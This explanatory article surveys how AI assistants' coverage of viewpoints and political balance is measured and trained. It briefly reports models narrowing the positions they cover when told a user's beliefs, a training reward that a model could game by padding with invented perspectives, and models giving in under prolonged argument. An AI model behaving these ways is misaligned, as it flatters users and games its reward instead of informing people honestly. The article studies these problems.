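Recruiting a thousand people is expensive, so Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) used existing Reddit discussions in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. Their test, PluralEval, draws on about 1,200 threads about economics, politics and personal conflicts. It splits each comment into single opinions and groups those that mean the same thing. An AI judge then identifies which of these opinions a model's answer expresses.

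Models covered fewer positions when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Most of the audits described earlier would have missed this because they tested for changes in the assistant's stance.

Telling models a user's belief also affected which opinions they judged to be popular. In one check, GPT-4.1 was asked to pick the more upvoted of two opinions from threads about personal conflicts. It was right 77.4 percent of the time when it wasn't told the user's belief, and 71.2 percent when it was. An assistant that tells people how many others agree with them could therefore overstate the number.

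One of the paper's reviewers on OpenReview noted that the test counts the positions a model covers across several answers to the same question, whereas a user normally reads one. This is a milder form of the problem with the 100 one-sided answers. Another reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and politically skewed. Mundada and colleagues accept this point and say they will present their results as specific to Reddit, but the method could also use other sources of opinion.

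### How many positions are there?

Every coverage score depends on a list of positions, and there is no single correct way to draw one up, so the same answer can get different scores. Some people who want to keep cars on the streets might be worried about deliveries to shops, and others about ambulances. If researchers split C into two positions for that reason, the coverage of the example answer falls from 2 of 3 to 2 of 4. If they split A instead, because some people want cleaner air and others want safer streets, and the answer mentions both reasons, its coverage rises to 3 of 4.

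The score weighted by people stays at 80 percent through both changes, which is a good reason to report it alongside the simple score. However, merging positions can hide real differences. An answer that gave A 20 percent of its space, B 60 percent and C 20 percent would be 0.30 away from public opinion. If researchers merged A and B into "expand car-free streets", the distance would fall to 0, even though the answer gave more space to B, the less popular of the two.

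Yang and colleagues give a small example of the same problem, in which people and a model list uses for a rope. The people's four answers are to lasso cattle, to lasso "cows and steer", to make a swing, and to wear it as a belt. The model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and a third use that none of the people mentioned. The researchers match each response separately, so the model covers 3 of the people's 4 answers. If the two lasso answers were counted as one idea, it would cover 2 of 3.

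Poole-Dayan and colleagues group people by their votes, so the positions reflect what participants agreed with rather than a computed similarity between sentences. But 1,208 people answered only three questions each, which left about 60 people per question, and the political questions produced an average of 9.6 groups. A typical group therefore had about six members, and the group with 5 percent of participants on gun control probably had three. In a group that small, one unusually generous rater could determine whether a model was counted as covering the position.

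Mundada and colleagues had people compare PluralEval's groups with those from another AI-based method. People preferred PluralEval's groups 65.5 percent of the time, which suggests that these groups are better, but not that they are correct.

Perfect coverage may also be an unrealistic standard. Yang and colleagues measured how well one sample of people covered the responses of another sample of the same size on two word-based creativity tests and on Harry Potter fan fiction. Coverage was about 89 percent on all three tasks, while the five small models averaged between 35 and 47 percent. None of these tasks involves politics, but the same comparison would be useful there because it shows how much of a shortfall comes from the list itself.

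### How well AI judges detect positions

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most teams use a language model to detect positions. Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of their model's decisions and found 80 percent agreement. In most of the errors, the model had matched an opinion to an answer that was on the same topic but subtly different. The sample was balanced between matches and non-matches. If that means 50 of each, and nearly all 20 errors were false matches, people would have rejected as many as 40 percent of the model's matches.

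Mundada and colleagues reply that the judge is lenient with every model, so comparisons between models still hold. That is reasonable if the models write in similar ways. Long, vague answers give a lenient judge more to accept, so a model that writes them could gain more from the judge's errors than one that writes short, precise answers.

In the climate study described earlier, Peter and colleagues checked how well GPT-5-mini did a simpler task, extracting the key terms from an answer. It found 94 percent of the terms that human annotators had identified in 195 answers. Its combined accuracy score of 0.84 implies that the annotators had not chosen about a quarter of the terms it reported. An AI judge that misses little but reports too much will tend to make answers look more varied than they are.

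*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can count and match opinions, supports the same conclusion. Leading models overestimated how many distinct viewpoints a text contained and misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point before arguing against it. Assistants often write concessions, such as "Car-free streets may hurt some shops, but most studies find that trade recovers". A judge could credit this answer with representing the shopkeepers' position, even though the sentence mentions that position only to dismiss it. But the benchmark draws on noisy Reddit comments, and people checked only a limited part of it.

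Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave their AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harder task of predicting how a particular person would rate an answer. They gave it the person's written view and that person's ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the average of the person's other ratings as the prediction had an average error of 0.70 points, so the judge improved little on the human ratings alone.

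The researchers nevertheless report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores based on human ratings and those based on the judge. This figure overstates how well the judge matches people, because the researchers replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time and kept them for the other seven. If all eight models are ranked on the judge's published scores alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The biggest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked second from last and the judge ranked first. The models' scores were close together, so small errors could change the order, but a developer choosing between similar models needs the order to be right.

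### Training models to cover more

A score can also be used as a training target. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present several perspectives without being told to. They started with 218,000 social situations, each with machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed. They then removed the many near-duplicates and made sure that every situation had at least five distinct perspectives.

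During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, each with a list of perspectives and a summary for the user. A second program measures how similar each perspective on the list is to each one in the reference set. It accepts a pair only if each is the other's best match and they are similar enough, then removes both before finding the next pair. Without this rule, one vague sentence about "doing the right thing" could count as covering half of the reference set. The program also masks words from the question, because two opposing perspectives can look alike when both repeat its wording.

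The model gets a higher reward for covering more of the reference set, avoiding repetition in its own list, and following the format. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In an automatic test of how well answers expressed the reference perspectives, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 16.6 before training. Asking it for several perspectives raised the score to 27.2, and training raised it to 46.7. The trained model also beat GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model nearly seven times its size, by 37 percent.

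Fu and colleagues also changed the question they put to an AI judge. OvertonBench measures how well an answer represents one particular person, but they had trained their models to present a wide range of views rather than to answer a single user. The change makes sense, since a person who reads five perspectives may feel that only one of them is theirs. However, scores from the new question are not comparable with the 0.39 from human participants, and a model could improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

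This training shows that small models can learn to give broader answers. It is less clear that readers would benefit. The program calculates coverage from the list of perspectives, but the user reads the summary, and the only reward for the summary is a small one for reusing the perspectives' names. Each perspective also counts equally, so the model is not rewarded for telling the reader that one has wide support and another almost none.

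The reward also allows padding. A model loses points for repeating itself but not for inventing a distinct perspective that no one holds. Such a perspective can't match anything in the reference set, but it doesn't reduce coverage. A model that listed 50 perspectives would probably cover more of the set than one that chose ten carefully.

One safeguard is to report, alongside coverage, the share of the model's positions that real people hold. The padded answer in the table would score 3 of 4 on this measure. Yang and colleagues use a version of this check, and two of the model's three ideas in the rope example pass it. When they raised the setting that makes a model's word choices more random, average coverage on the test of unusual uses for objects rose from 21 to 50 percent, but the share of responses within the human range fell from 97 to 92 percent. Most of the added variety was therefore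 within the human range, but the part that fell outside it would not have been visible from coverage alone. The check also penalises good ideas that nobody in the sample had.

### Order and tone

An answer can pass all these tests and still favour one side. Two days before the first round of Brazil's October 2026 presidential election, *IAs evitam indicar voto, mas Lula aparece antes de Flávio Bolsonaro* (Caparroz, 2026) reported on a study of AI systems by FGV, a Brazilian research institution. The systems avoided recommending a candidate, but they named President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva first in 98.7 percent of the answers that mentioned both him and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro.

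If each of those answers had given the two men equal space, coverage would be 2 of 2 and the distance from an even split would be 0. If the order were random, Lula would come first in about half of the answers. The actual order is extremely lopsided, but none of the scores described so far would reflect that.

Caparroz's article says that the order is not a sign of political preference. Lula may have been listed first because far more text mentions him, since he was the sitting president and had held the office before. The systems may also have followed the polls. Harrison and Leme (2026), in *Poll Tracker*, write that Bolsonaro defied poll expectations by finishing first, with 47 percent to Lula's 45. Alphabetical order can't be the reason, because both "Flávio" and "Bolsonaro" come before "Lula". The finding does not show that the order affected any votes.

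Order matters more when an assistant presents its list as a ranking. In an audit published by Brazil's federal prosecution service (MPF, 2026), researchers asked seven assistants in May whom to vote for. The assistants ranked candidates more often than they had in March, before a new electoral court resolution took effect. Even without a theory of fair representation, a developer can remove an accidental ordering by shuffling the names, and an auditor can detect one by counting how often each name comes first.

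Tone is harder to measure. "Economists have found that A works, though some residents complain" and "Residents have good reasons to oppose A, though some economists defend it" mention the same two positions in about the same number of words, but would leave a reader with different impressions. People can rate how slanted an answer seems, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared such ratings from an earlier study with their own coverage scores for seven models. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions, but the earlier study had ranked it the second most slanted.

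Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the two measures clearly capture different things. An assistant can seem neutral by giving a bland answer that leaves out every minority view, while an assistant that states several positions forcefully gives each reader something to object to.

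## How much of an answer each position should get

In the car-free streets example, residents split 50/30/20 between expanding the streets broadly (A), expanding them with exemptions (B) and keeping current access for cars (C). The answer that divided its space 70/30/0 was 0.20 away from public opinion. Public opinion is only one possible standard. If a panel of transport experts splits 80/15/5, the same answer is 0.15 away from expert opinion. If the standard is an equal share for each position, the answer is 0.37 away.

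| Answer (space for A/B/C) | Distance from the public (50/30/20) | Distance from the experts (80/15/5) | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30/0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 50/30/20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 80/15/5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Equal thirds | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0 |

No answer can satisfy all three standards. The public and the experts are 0.30 apart, so an answer's distances from the two add up to at least 0.30. A split of 65/22.5/12.5, halfway between them, is 0.15 from each. A developer who chose the standard after seeing the scores could make the same answer look fair or slanted.

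### Matching the public

A developer who allots space by public opinion doesn't have to judge which ideas are good. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such rule as representing people rather than ideas, because a position is included when enough people hold it. This suits questions of value, such as how much of a street should go to cars, where a planner's preference arguably counts no more than a shopkeeper's.

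The developer has to decide which public to match. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem for general products such as ChatGPT, which people use worldwide. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) propose that the model choose a population for each question, such as the user's country for a question about national military service. But even a question about one city can involve several publics. Suppose as many people drive into the city as live there, and these commuters split 20/30/50. Including them changes the reference to 35/30/35, and the distance of the 70/30/0 answer rises from 0.20 to 0.35.

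Reliable numbers can also be hard to find. In *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues could compare models' answers with a 2024 United Nations survey, country by country, but most questions people ask an assistant have no such survey. The model could estimate the share of people who hold each position itself, but *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that models understate the differences between groups, predicting too much concern about the climate among less concerned Americans and too little among more concerned ones. They also predicted the same differences between men and women in every racial group, which was wrong for Black Americans.

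The public can also be mistaken. If 40 percent of people believe something false, an assistant that matches public opinion will give that belief 40 percent of its answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the reference to reasonable positions, but someone still has to judge which positions are reasonable.

### Matching the experts

Someone who asks whether car-free streets hurt shops probably wants to know what happened to shops elsewhere rather than what the neighbours think. People who have studied the sales figures are more likely to know what happened. This is the best argument for following experts, and it applies to most questions of fact.

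The choice of experts matters as much as the choice of public. If the invented panel consists of transport planners, a panel of retail economists or ambulance managers could split quite differently. As with immigration, experts can estimate a policy's effects but have no special authority on how much those effects matter.

An assistant could use both standards, following experts on a policy's effects and the public on whether to adopt it. Stray and colleagues warn that facts and values are hard to separate in practice. People's values affect which sources they trust, and the researchers suspect that most disputes about facts are really disputes about sources and how to interpret them.

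### Treating the sides equally

Equal treatment requires no poll or panel. The philosopher John Rawls' idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own position in society also supports it. Someone who didn't know whether they would support A or C might well want both positions to get the same space. The rule especially protects small groups: C's supporters are a fifth of the population but get a third of the answer.

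On settled facts, the same rule produces false balance. Suppose 97 of 100 climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet and three don't. Equal space gives the three dissenters almost 17 times their share, and a reader new to the subject could easily conclude that scientists are divided. Equal shares also depend on how an auditor counts the positions. If the auditor splits C in two, as in the earlier example, its supporters are entitled to half of the answer.

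Stray and colleagues avoid counting words by measuring whether both sides approve of an answer. They first rule out any answer for which there is an alternative that one side likes more and the other likes at least as much. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. For example, suppose three answers get approval scores of 70 and 50, 65 and 64, and 55 and 55 from the two sides. The third has no gap, but it is ruled out because both sides prefer the second. The second then wins because its gap is smaller than the first's.

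The researchers tested this idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 policy questions that depend heavily on values, such as abortion and gun control. Each participant rated one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it. Approval scores run from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
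| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, no special instructions | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side scored the balanced answer only about 0.06 lower than an answer that agreed with them, and the balanced answer won on 60 percent of the issues. This suggests a company could offer balanced answers without driving away partisan users. Grok's ordinary answers were nearly as even on average, but both sides liked them less than the balanced ones. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a similar finding by Andrew Hall and two coauthors. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them.

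Some people objected strongly to balance, which the averages don't show. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". People also rated an answer that took their own side almost exactly as fair as the balanced one, so asking users whether an answer is fair would not reveal an assistant that only agrees with them. Approval is not evidence of truth either. Stray and colleagues excluded purely factual questions, and they only hypothesise that requiring approval from both sides would push answers toward accuracy.

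### How Wikipedia and the BBC handle it

Editors had to decide how much space to give each view long before AI assistants did. Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, its editors cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. A view's popularity with the public or with the editors themselves doesn't count. The belief that the Earth is flat has its own article, but editors don't present it as a rival theory in the main article on the Earth.

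Due weight is close to the expert standard, except that it counts publications rather than panel members. If the drivers who support C rarely write anything that Wikipedia accepts as a source, C will get much less than 20 percent of an article on car-free streets. Editors must also decide which views are too "fringe" to include, and Stray and colleagues note that this is harder for an assistant, which has to respond to whatever people ask. Wikipedia's editors can debate a borderline case in public for months, while an assistant settles it in seconds and only one user sees the result.

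The BBC's standard is "due" impartiality, meaning that the right balance depends on the subject and on what the audience expects, so programmes don't have to give every view equal time. The BBC also doesn't have to be neutral about basic democratic principles such as the right to vote. During election campaigns, British broadcasters take account of parties' past and current support, so public opinion helps determine the balance. On climate science, the BBC follows the experts, and in 2018 it told its journalists they did not need an outright denier to balance a report.

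Varying the standard to suit the question seems more sensible than applying one standard to everything. But an assistant still has to classify each question, and many mix facts with values. Whether to ban new petrol cars, for example, depends on climate science, the cost of the alternatives and how much people value choice. The BBC can also achieve balance across several programmes, which an assistant can't do for a user who asks only once.

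### When a minority earns a mention

A short answer has room for only a few positions, so a developer needs a rule for leaving some out. Voting theorists have studied a similar problem in committee elections, with candidates in place of positions. Suppose n people elect a committee of k members. Under justified representation, if a group of at least n/k people all support the same candidate, the committee must include someone whom at least one member of the group supports.

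With 100 residents and three places, a group needs at least 34 people (100/3 ≈ 33.3) to claim a place, and only A has that many. With five places the threshold is 20, so C, with exactly 20 supporters, earns a mention. Large groups can reasonably ask for more than one place. Kraiczy and colleagues use a stronger rule that gives a group twice the size of the threshold a claim to two places, a group three times the size a claim to three, and so on.

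| Places in the answer | People needed per place | Places guaranteed to A, B and C | Places left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 25 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5, 3, 2 | 0 |

These are minimums. An answer with three places may include C, but if the supporters of B and C have nothing in common, it could also give all three places to arguments for A without breaking the rule. The supporters of B and C probably do agree on something, though. If all 50 of them would endorse a statement that ambulances and delivery vans must keep their access, they form a group of more than 34 and together have a claim to a place.

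A language model can help find such a statement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use the same model to predict how well a statement would represent each person and to write new statements that suit a group. Their procedure finds a statement that represents n/k people well, sets those people aside, and repeats the process with the rest.

They tried this on abortion policy, turning the written opinions of 100 Americans into five statements. They then matched each statement to 20 people from a new sample of 100. Of those 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. Five statements can therefore represent most people on a very divisive subject. But an assistant would still have to turn these separate statements into an answer.

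Deciding that an answer should mention a position leaves open how much space to give it. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. An answer with one short statement for each side satisfies the plain rule, but the researchers consider it potentially very misleading because it gives both sides equal space. Their stricter rule gives each group control over a share of the words proportional to its size, so the majority's opinion fills nine tenths of the answer.

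If words were divided in proportion to support, a 200-word answer about car-free streets would give A 100 words, B 60 and C 40. If explaining C takes at least 30 words, the answer must be at least 150 words long to include it. A position with 2 percent support that also takes 30 words to explain would need a 1,500-word answer. Someone who asks for one sentence will therefore get only the most popular position, even from an assistant with no slant, and a developer who shortens answers for busy users is also deciding which minority positions to leave out.

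Kraiczy and colleagues have begun to adapt this theory to assistants. In their design, a model might simulate 1,000 people, select ten of them for each question, and combine their answers. Their method represented the simulated people better than random selection did. They did not test whether it represented real people, and they left writing the combined answer to later research. The guarantee weakens as the simulations diverge from the people they imitate, and models' errors about American climate opinion suggest that this could be a serious problem.

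All these rules count people, so a false belief with 20 supporters in 100 also gets one of five places. Stray and colleagues mostly accept this because they think suppressing a widely held belief is usually unwise, with exceptions such as incitement to violence. An assistant could also mention the belief and explain why it is wrong, which would inform the user without presenting the question as open.

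### What developers' tests count as fair

AI companies test their own models for political bias, and US federal agencies can now ask vendors for the results. Each test implies a standard, even if the company doesn't call it one.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five versions of a question that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One neutral question concerns the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged conservative one begins by saying that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults:

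- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one response in 20 were about politics, the rate among political responses could be as high as 0.2 percent, which is still low.

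This test requires an answer to include the legitimate views and to stay equally objective however the user words the question. It doesn't set how much space each view should get, so an answer that splits its space 50/30/20 among three views and one that splits it equally could both pass. The company also decides which views are legitimate, because it wrote the grading instructions and the sample answers that guided them.

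Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to measuring equal treatment. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposing political sides. For example, one request might be to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, the two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because it had its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

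The mirror from the earlier example could get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing an equally good essay for each side, even though each reader would see only their own view. This is a reasonable way to treat people who ask for a one-sided essay, but it means the score can't detect an echo chamber. Anthropic therefore also measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 35 percent.

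Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, which agreed on 92 percent of the even-handedness judgments. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another only 85 percent of the time. Agreement between models doesn't prove that either is right, since both could make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Anthropic's grader didn't, such as when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had requested.

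Stray and colleagues criticise developers' tests for reducing politics to liberals and conservatives, and for not asking people what they think of the answers. Their own ratings suggest that both criticisms matter. The conservative side approved of a newer GPT model's ordinary answers 0.12 less than the liberal side did, but the lean varied by issue, and on school vouchers most models' answers were more popular with conservatives. Stray and colleagues also call the developers' methods opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic, since it published its questions and grading instructions.

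Timoneda points out that OpenAI and Anthropic vary the slant of the question but not the identity of the user, a gap that matters more for echo chambers. Both tests also stop after one response. Neither could detect a model that gives in after ten minutes of argument, or the small shift that researchers found when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of real users. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, and Anthropic's mostly concerns American politics and counts every topic equally, regardless of how much people care about it.

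### A preference for whatever is already in place

A test that measures only left or right lean can miss other kinds of slant. In October 2026, Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo published a study of whether chatbots favour existing policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of the study's dilemmas, in which a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1 percent. A chatbot advised against the pause. When the staffer said the pause was already policy and asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

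The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 questions for each of six chatbots and 28,800 in total. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots said to go ahead 70 percent of the time when the plan was already in place and 34 percent when it was new.

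*How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course. That figure is an odds ratio, and the rate itself only about doubled. The two overall percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios. The effect is large either way. Switching assistants would probably not help, because only 6.2 percent of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models showed the same pattern.

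Some caution about change is reasonable, because a new policy can cause harm that nobody foresaw. Wynes thinks a preference for the status quo may be good in areas such as proven medical advice, and the study found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or home heating advice. But the chatbots may be more cautious than the people they advise. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier study in which models endorsed inaction more often than humans did, even when acting might have helped more people.

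An assistant with this habit would tend to favour C in a city that still lets cars in everywhere, and A in a city that has already closed its streets to them. If a test averaged the answers from both cities, the slants could cancel out, even though residents of each would have heard too little about the alternative.
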